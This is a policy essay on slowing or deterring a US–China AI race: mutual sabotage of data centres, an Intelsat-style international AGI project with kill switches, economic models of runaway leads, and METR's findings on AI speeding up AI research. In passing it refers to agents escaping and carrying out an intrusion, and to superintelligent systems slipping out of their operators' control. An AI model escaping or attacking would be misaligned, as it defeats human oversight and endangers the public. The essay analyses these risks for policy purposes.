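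This leverage may also be weakening. The Korea Times article cites a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in the article that Beijing has grown more confident about making its own chips. But Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chan is right, the United States should make its offer soon, while losing American computing power would still hurt China.

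Throttling can shorten that period, because it pushes Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends the earlier access to offshore data centres partly because it drew business away from China's own chipmakers. The column also cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks. Both effects could be real, in which case throttling would give Washington more leverage this year and less in five years.

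Others think the whole approach is mistaken. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay, argues that American controls have blocked progress towards an international safety regime, and that anyone who expects to isolate rivals until they accept a bargain is in for a "rude awakening". China also has leverage. It processes much of the world's rare earths, metals that car and weapons manufacturers need, and it restricted their export in response to Trump's 2025 tariffs. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* calls the retaliation effective and says Trump backed down.

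The truce that followed is the closest thing to a precedent for trading away restrictions. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reports that in October 2025 China paused its newest rare earth restrictions for a year, while the United States paused the expansion of its export control list. Each side could see what the other had given up, and either could reverse its own concession. A pacing deal would be harder because the United States would trade chips, which both sides can count, for restraint in research, which would take inspectors effort to confirm.

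### Who would enforce the deal

The penalty in the example deters cheating only if the victim is willing to impose it. Cutting off trade also hurts the country that does it, and the cheat can retaliate. If Beijing thinks Washington would punish a violation only half the time, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 40% to 57%. Trump's retreat in 2025 may encourage that belief, and American companies that profit from sales to China would lobby against a penalty.

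Enforcement of the existing chip controls gives little reason for confidence. ChinaTalk complains of "zero consequences for three million chips" and says that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", after the French bank that paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions. According to a congressional summary described by Khaleej Times, the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance sent edits to the conditions that Washington planned to attach to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and a lawyer for Nvidia passed on their position. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the changes.

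*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December note from the research firm Rhodium Group, sets out two courses for American policy: using the controls to bargain with China, or enforcing them robustly. Rhodium expects something in between. That could be the worst choice for a pacing deal, since half-enforced controls would still anger Beijing but give it little reason to fear a penalty.

Rented computing power would be a better reward for keeping a deal than chip sales, because an American-controlled data centre could cut off a Chinese customer within hours. Chips that the United States had already sold would keep working after a violation. But renting is unattractive to China, which wants to escape this kind of dependence. China might accept it if it could withdraw something just as quickly in return, such as rare earth supplies.

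The terms also have to be clear enough for both governments to recognise a violation. The Diplomat points out that several informal deals between the two countries fell apart in 2025 because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. A promise to develop AI "at a responsible pace" would probably fail for the same reason. A numerical limit on compute for automated research would leave less to argue about, though a developer could still get more out of the same compute with better algorithms.

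### Countries outside the deal

Countries that don't sign would benefit from the lower risk without slowing down, and some could earn money by helping others avoid the limits. Chip smuggling shows how strong that temptation is. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, tells ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He calls Southeast Asia a massive smuggling hub and says demand that used to go to China had moved to these four countries. If a pacing deal limited large training runs in the United States and China, companies from both would have a reason to move those runs to a country with spare electricity and no inspectors.

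The November rule covers all four countries and Brazil, but closing one route makes the others more valuable. ChinaTalk warns that a rule that stops at the US border could move China's rented computing from Malaysia to the suburbs of Washington. A pacing deal would have to cover a company's computing wherever it is, and the host countries would want something in return, such as guaranteed access to chips if they admit inspectors.

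An outsider is less likely to overtake the signatories under a slowdown than under a halt. Suppose outsiders are 24 months behind, in line with Scher and colleagues' estimate, and keep working at full speed. They would catch up in two years if the frontier stood still, but in four if it moved at half speed. The two countries could use the extra time to bring others into the agreement.

China would probably want other countries involved from the beginning. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). On 17 July, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, along with cooperation centres in several regions. Governments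 that have just been promised this help may resent a bilateral deal that limits the AI available to them, and Beijing would not want to take the blame.

Washington prefers to deal with Beijing directly and opposes what Trump calls globalist regulation. That position could still be reconciled with a wider agreement if the United States and China first agreed on limits for their own companies and then opened the deal to other countries. Both would have to offer those countries enough to join, and they would have to offer more as more countries became able to host large training runs.

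## The cases for deterrence and for a shared international project

A negotiated slowdown requires the United States and China to agree on a pace and let each other check that they are keeping to it. Some researchers doubt they will, and have looked for other ways to avoid an all-out race. One is deterrence, which relies on each government's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects. Another is for several countries to build the most advanced systems together, so that none has to fear what another would do with a lead.

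### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set out the sabotage idea in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

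The argument starts with a country that seems about to build a superintelligence alone. The country might use the system to invent weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent, or it might lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a strong reason to stop the project, by force if necessary.

They also have the means to carry out sabotage. Frontier training depends on billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. A government that understands this should hold back, because trying to race ahead would provoke sabotage.

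Rivals might act on fear alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls it "trampling" if the United States uses its dominance in AI to undermine another country's survival. Foreign governments may worry greatly about trampling even while nobody knows whether such dominance is technically possible.

The threat applies mainly to one red line, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, and not to all AI development. Governments would respond first with spying and warnings, then with covert interference and cyberattacks, and would physically attack data centres only if milder measures failed. The early steps would show that a government was serious while there was still time to negotiate.

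MIRI's draft treaty also allows attacks, but only as a last resort against work the treaty bans. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines and accept inspections, and they think mutual vulnerability would give both sides a reason to do so. They hope the arrangement will last some years, until something more stable can replace it.

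### Doubts about the threat

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so a leader could advance in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify attacking it. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while people still directed it. A red line at full autonomy would therefore permit a large speed-up, while a stricter one would prohibit what leading companies already do.

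Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. But a blackout is obvious immediately, while a company might automate its research over many months. David Abecassis of MIRI worries instead that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, it would take months or years.

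A government also has to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a government could miss an advance that lets one country dominate, or sabotage a project that posed no threat. Both mistakes seem quite likely. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company. An escaped agent's attack could also look like sabotage by another government.

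Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the sabotage would succeed. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an argument he and two colleagues made in 2025, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Developers might also spread future training over many sites or move it into hardened ones. Supporters of MAIM can answer that delaying one critical project is much easier than destroying an industry, and that moving everything to safer sites would be expensive and would slow the leader down.

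Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Suppose a government thinks an attack has a 60% chance of ending its project. It would still have a 40% chance of finishing if it carried on, and no chance if it stopped voluntarily. The threat therefore gives it no reason to stop unless an attack would do further damage or complying would let it keep something valuable. The RAND critics similarly argued that halting is about as bad for a country as being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that governments would threaten only the riskiest methods, so a country that complied could still improve its AI with safer ones. This reply works only if the country's rival can tolerate a lead that grows more slowly.

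An attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If China did intend to attack, it would have to do so before the American project could protect itself. The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other closely and may strike early on poor evidence.

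Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and that clear warnings would reduce them. They are right that a frightened government might attack without any doctrine. But a doctrine would also encourage both governments to prepare attacks in peacetime, which could cause alarm. Taiwan adds to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, and once fighting had begun, attacks on American data centres would seem much less far-fetched.

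Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the case for MAIM into three claims and puts a rough probability on each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- China acts on this fear and delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

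Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, but all the claims have to hold, so even at 80% for each, the total would be only about 50%.

A six-month delay would use up most of the current American lead, if the estimates that put it at about eight months are right. But Delaney notes that China has little reason to attack while it expects to keep up, for example by copying or stealing American models. The danger of an attack would therefore be greatest if the United States achieved the growing lead of 12–24 months that Anthropic recommends.

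### Resilience instead of threats

MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Delaney's list of policies for MAIM's supporters includes building data centres far from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security might reassure one rival, but it would also help criminals and other governments steal model weights.

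Two RAND proposals recommend the opposite. In the first, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would disperse, conceal and harden its data centres and prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Mueller was one of the 2025 critics.

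The United States could begin most of this work alone, and much of it would be useful even if superintelligence never came. Mazarr's version depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and be stronger in some fields than in others, so that no country gains absolute power all at once. If he is wrong, a country may break its promise not to attack at the first sign that a rival is pulling ahead. Dispersed and hidden data centres would also be much harder to inspect, which could rule out a later agreement to slow down.

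### CERN, Baruch and Intelsat as models

A shared project would address the fear behind the sabotage that one country alone will control the strongest AI. Proposals for such a project draw on several earlier models. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets countries share equipment that few could afford on their own. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites.

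| | CERN-like project | Baruch-like authority | Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments contribute according to national income | The authority owns the dangerous facilities | US 52%; eight other founders 15%; other countries and companies up to 33% |
| Voting | One vote per country | No national veto over penalties | By share, with higher thresholds for major decisions |
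| Access to models | Open publication | Licences for safe uses | Restricted paid access |
| Security | Little secrecy | Inspections and a ban on national projects | Split, encrypted weights and kill switches |

People use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a shared computing centre for any large AI project, a programme for public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and a laboratory for safety research. None of these would stop companies from racing to build stronger models elsewhere. If a CERN-like project built frontier models itself, it could not keep CERN's tradition of open publication, because anyone could then copy the weights. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) was an early proposal for an international body devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly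 all the work people do.

A worldwide authority modelled on the Baruch Plan would have the best claim to act for everyone and the best chance of including China. But the philosopher William MacAskill considers a project led by the United Nations less feasible than one led by the United States and its allies, because it would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council. He makes this argument in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal he describes as tentative, published by the research organisation Forethought.

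His preferred model is Intelsat because it shared power without asking the United States to give up control. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some European governments had to agree. For matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

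Intelsat's members invested capital, shared the returns and had free access to the technical data. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Between 1969 and 1971 governments negotiated new terms, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. The governments privatised the organisation in 2001.

### How an Intelsat for AGI would work

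The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10^27 FLOP. That threshold is a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft and twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so the rule would not restrict known models.

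The United States would win any vote that needed only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. If all shares counted, the nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just over the threshold. But companies could buy shares without gaining votes. If they bought all 23% for sale, and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%. It would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and the only real check would be the need for support from five other founders. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the requirement for founders' support, which would have to be restored to give the allies a dependable say.

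MacAskill also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. He proposes this only "if technically feasible". Protecting a model in use is probably the hard part, because someone has to assemble the weights to run it and half the machines would be in the United States.

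Countries outside the project would share the benefits if they kept to the compute limit and did not attack members. They could buy cheap access to approved models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and every country qualified, the 10% would come to about $12 per person. For most governments the promise about sovereignty would be worth more than the money, but it would be harder to enforce once the members had a superintelligence. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and be shut out of AI-related trade.

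### Objections to a shared project

A shared international project would put enormous power in one organisation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first developer of AGI could become a world government in practice if progress is then fast and stays concentrated in one project. In a proposal for Forethought, MacAskill argues that an alliance would be safer than an American government project, since each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. But an alliance would concentrate power more than several well-regulated private companies would, and it might reduce innovation.

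More members also mean more people who could leak or steal the technology. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought this could be enough to rule out a multilateral project. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a few founders, ideally the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing agreement. The 2026 proposal adds four more countries because their place in the chip industry gives them bargaining power with Washington, but including them makes secrets somewhat harder to keep. Intelsat faced a milder version of this problem because American arms export rules made it hard to obtain information from military satellite programmes.

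China is the largest difficulty. Under MacAskill's proposal, it could join and buy shares but not be a founder, because he presumes that Washington would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Even if China bought the entire 23% stake for sale, the founders could outvote it on every major decision. It would receive profits and information but give up its own frontier training, which looks much like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. If it stayed out, the race would continue, and Beijing would have the same reasons to consider sabotaging the project as it would if the project were purely American.

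Setting up the project would take time. Governments took two years to get from the American satellite law of 1962 to the first Intelsat agreement, which was quick for a new international organisation. At that pace, negotiations beginning now would finish in late 2028, around the time Anthropic expects transformative AI. MacAskill proposes saving time by starting with a small group and an interim agreement, then settling permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. This approach worked for satellites partly because everyone expected the American advantage to shrink. An American advantage in AGI might grow instead, which would leave the allies with less bargaining power when the permanent terms were negotiated.

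The larger training runs could also bring dangerous AI sooner. MacAskill accepts this risk because he thinks a project far ahead of its competitors could pause at the most dangerous moments without losing its lead. Anyone who shares MIRI's doubts about control would think the chance to pause doesn't justify the risk.

### Why Washington might agree, and what others could build without it

By joining a shared project, the United States could split costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to start a rival project or to withhold what it needs, including the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. These threats are far-fetched today, as Forethought acknowledges, but governments might behave differently if they thought superintelligence was close. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes an agreement unlikely for now, although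 a consortium that the United States controlled would be easier for it to accept.

Countries outside the United States and China could also start on their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these "bridge powers" share the early, most general stage of training, combine specialised data and fund research that depends less on scale. They could then sell reliable AI to industries that want more control over their tools. The paper's 29 contributors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cite CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The partnership would add a third competitor at the frontier, but it might also give its members more influence over an American-led project.

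Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry and should not try to become self-sufficient. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, wants a serious debate about reaching the frontier. But he complains that existing European plans are badly underfunded and that their supporters have not worked out how to protect such a project from American pressure. Washington could restrict the chips the project depends on. Europe could retaliate by restricting chipmaking machines, but that would eventually reduce its own supply of chips.

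## Whether a lead grows or shrinks: the economic models

Countries without frontier AI have the most reason to build their own if the leader will keep pulling away, but if leads in AI fade, they can wait and copy. Leads in older technologies usually faded. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma gives Britain's early lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples in his essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarises a longer report of the same name. AI might be different because it can do research itself, so a country with better AI may also improve it faster. Several researchers have tried to work out when this faster improvement would outweigh copying.

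### Bostrom's comparison

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom argues that whether a project can come to dominate the world depends largely on how many months or years it is ahead of the next project and how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

If the follower is eight months behind and the takeoff lasts ten years, both projects go through it almost together, and the follower has years to copy, buy or steal what it lacks. If the takeoff instead lasts three months, the leader finishes five months before the follower begins, and it may use its superintelligence to prevent the follower from starting.

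When the takeoff lasts about as long as the follower's delay, comparing the two gives little indication of whether the lead will grow or shrink. That then depends on how quickly the leader can turn better AI into more research, income and chips, and on how quickly the follower can copy. Economic models are meant to describe both.

### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a country that came to produce nearly all the world's output might dominate the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

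Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same. Davidson expects AGI to change this because a country could then invest its output in more labour, in the form of chips that run AI workers and robots that do physical work. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

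A simple equation illustrates the argument:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of an economy at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate equals k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.03, two economies that start at 1 and 0.5 develop like this:

| Year | Leader's size | Leader's growth rate | Follower's size | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
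|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3% | 0.50 | 1.5% | 2:1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3% | 0.59 | 1.8% | 2.4:1 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 0.71 | 2.1% | 3.5:1 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 30% | 0.91 | 2.7% | 11:1 |

If both economies had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would still be 2:1. The follower always reaches a given size 33 years after the leader, but the ratio rises because the leader's economy expands far more in 33 years once growth has sped up. This is close to Bostrom's argument that a fixed delay matters more as progress gets faster.

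The equation can't hold for long, because it implies that the leader's output would become infinite shortly after year 33. Growth would have to slow before then, and the follower could start to catch up. Davidson thinks the leader might first make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would stay ahead even after others had learned the same technology.

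### Trade, chips, copying and precedent

The first of four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so a bloc of trading partners can grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a bloc that outgrew it. To leave everyone else behind, a country would need to produce more than half. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get there, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A quarter share can't grow eightfold, so the 70% figure holds only if American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

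But no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised firms in many places. Davidson imagines that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. America would keep its share of world output, and if its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. The example favours the leader because it assumes that output falls by the same proportion everywhere. A country that lost access to Dutch chipmaking machines might suffer far more than a rival that could still buy them.

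Copying is the objection Davidson takes most seriously. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can learn from the result. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the compute the model used to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems easier to build. A foreign buyer can also take a chip or robot apart to learn how it works.

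Commercial pressure would spread the technology too. AI workers are worth more when they have factories, raw materials and people to work with, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to make better robots in German factories, but Germany would then have the robots. The US government could ban such sales, which would raise America's share of future output but make the country poorer in the meantime.

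The last objection is that a group that breaks away sets a precedent for its own breakup. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join the first breakaway. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or a binding commitment could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

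Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Such an effort would most likely come from an alliance centered on the United States that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also come from a small group that has seized power and wants to dominate.

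### Whether copying could keep up

Copying might be easier to prevent than Davidson expects if people still have to do the copying. Suppose AI has made the leader's research a hundred times faster, while engineers abroad still need six months to work out how to make a new product. In those six months the leader would make 50 years of progress at the old pace, and the product would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI did the research, because few people would know anything worth stealing.

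This reply is strong if the follower has no comparable AI. But a country whose models were only slightly behind could use them to study the leader's products, which would speed up copying as well. It might even rent the leader's own models if several companies were competing to sell them.

Whether a lead grows or shrinks also depends heavily on how quickly anyone can build factories and robots. If progress in software slows after a burst and factories take years to multiply, the follower has time to catch up. Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals matched its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month. Davidson would bet against this happening soon after AGI, but finds it more plausible once AI has improved further.

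Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might not dominate it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but both have nuclear weapons and the United States can't dictate to either. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country would have to use its economic lead to develop a defence against those weapons or a way to disable them.

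### RAND's model of two blocs

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so he has to weigh it separately. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) includes both copying and the forces that work against it in one model. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which the gap keeps widening and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing, so a country may be far ahead without having such an advantage.

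The model compares a leader and a follower in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use it) and hardware (how much capacity they have to run it). When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantage has faded, two equations describe what happens:

Yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

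β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. λz is always negative in the simulations, because the use of AI spreads to the follower over time. λx can be negative or positive. If it is negative, copying closes the technology gap. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

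A lead can keep growing in any of three ways:

| Feedback loop | How it works | Simulated runs in which it produced a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Better AI speeds up work on the next AI | 1,942 |
| Hardware reinvestment | Income from AI buys chips, which allow wider use, which improves AI and raises income | 80 |
| Deployment flywheel | Wider use improves AI, which leads to still wider use | 2 |

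The flywheel makes a lead grow, even while rivals copy, if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Suppose both gaps would shrink on their own at about 20% a year, so that λx and λz are each −0.2 and their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (a product of 0.01) and grows if they are both 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's examples (a product of 0.81).

A chip shortage at first slows the leader, which can't run as much AI as it would like. But if the leader spends its extra income on chips, the shortage starts to protect its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford as many. The country that benefits doesn't have to be the one with the best model. Sytsma points out that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it this kind of advantage.

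### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of values at random and simulated 20 years with each. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

Sytsma then counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach that threshold. The leader reached it in 39% of runs with the shortest head start and slow investment, and in 62% of runs with the longest head start and fast investment. Over all 4,000 runs, the share was just over half.

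The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In the remaining runs, just over a quarter of the total, the gap was still growing after 20 years but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start made the gap more extreme but hardly affected whether it grew or shrank, which depended on the feedback loops.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the shorter essay, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest intelligence explosions took about three years.

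### Why half the runs is not a 50% chance

These results depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the numbers, so treating them as odds could mislead a government. λx could take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal likelihood, and that choice of range made the technology gap feed itself in about five of every eight runs, or roughly 2,500. In the earlier invented example of a mutual slowdown, the leader gained from signing only if its chance of lasting dominance was below 30%. If it used RAND's 39–62% as that chance, it would refuse to sign.

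About 78% of those 2,500 runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others, or about 5%. So the result depends mostly on whether λx is positive. If someone accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that self-improvement outruns copying, the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap falls from about 50% to 20%. At a 90% chance, it rises to about 70%.

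Sytsma based the lower end of the range on studies of how quickly the value of research fades. The upper end involves more guesswork. It assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that software accounts for half of the relevant technology, and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it. Sytsma chose the quarter "for simplicity". If only a tenth remained, the upper end would be about 0.2, and the technology gap would reinforce itself in only about two runs in five.

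The calculation also seems to measure the wrong thing. It estimates how much faster the leader would improve, while λx should measure how much the size of the gap speeds up its own growth. A leader that improves four times faster pulls ahead steadily, whereas with a λx of 0.5 the gap's growth keeps accelerating. At that value, a leader whose technology began 65% better would be more than 400 times ahead after five years, even without the other loops. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite.

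Sytsma does not present the results as forecasts. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task and stays under its operators' control, and it leaves out alliances and military responses. A version in which AI replaces workers less perfectly can still produce a decisive advantage, though probably at a different speed. Both versions are of little help in deciding whether to race if a government expects to lose control of its AI.

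### When a follower can still act

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, full-stack denial, would slow the leader's research and limit its hardware. Another, ecosystem containment, would keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

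| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak full-stack denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium full-stack denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

When a lead grows through income and chips, the feedback loop has several steps, and a follower can break the loop by weakening those steps. In an intelligence explosion, the research itself drives the gap, so limits on chips or markets mostly affect the gap's consequences. Part of this contrast, though, comes from how Sytsma designed the test. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values in the simulations go up to 0.5, so denial was too weak to make λx negative in most runs with an intelligence explosion.

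Timing matters most in an intelligence explosion, because the gap compounds while the follower waits. Strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of cases if it started early, but this share fell quickly as the gap widened. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

In these tests the follower restricts the leader. Today the United States, which is ahead, restricts China's access to chips, so the results don't show whether American export controls work. They are more relevant to China's options, such as withholding rare earths or sabotaging data centres. If Chinese leaders believed the model, they would have a reason to act before the gap grew, a danger critics also see in a strategy of deterrence.

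### Whether AI has begun to speed up AI research

The best evidence that better AI already helps build the next AI comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

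The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other methods give between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible reasons are that earlier tests understated what Anthropic's models could do, and that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

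The tests also cover tasks that are easy to check, which may make progress look faster than it is. But the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more of the research. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, although Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion.

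Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

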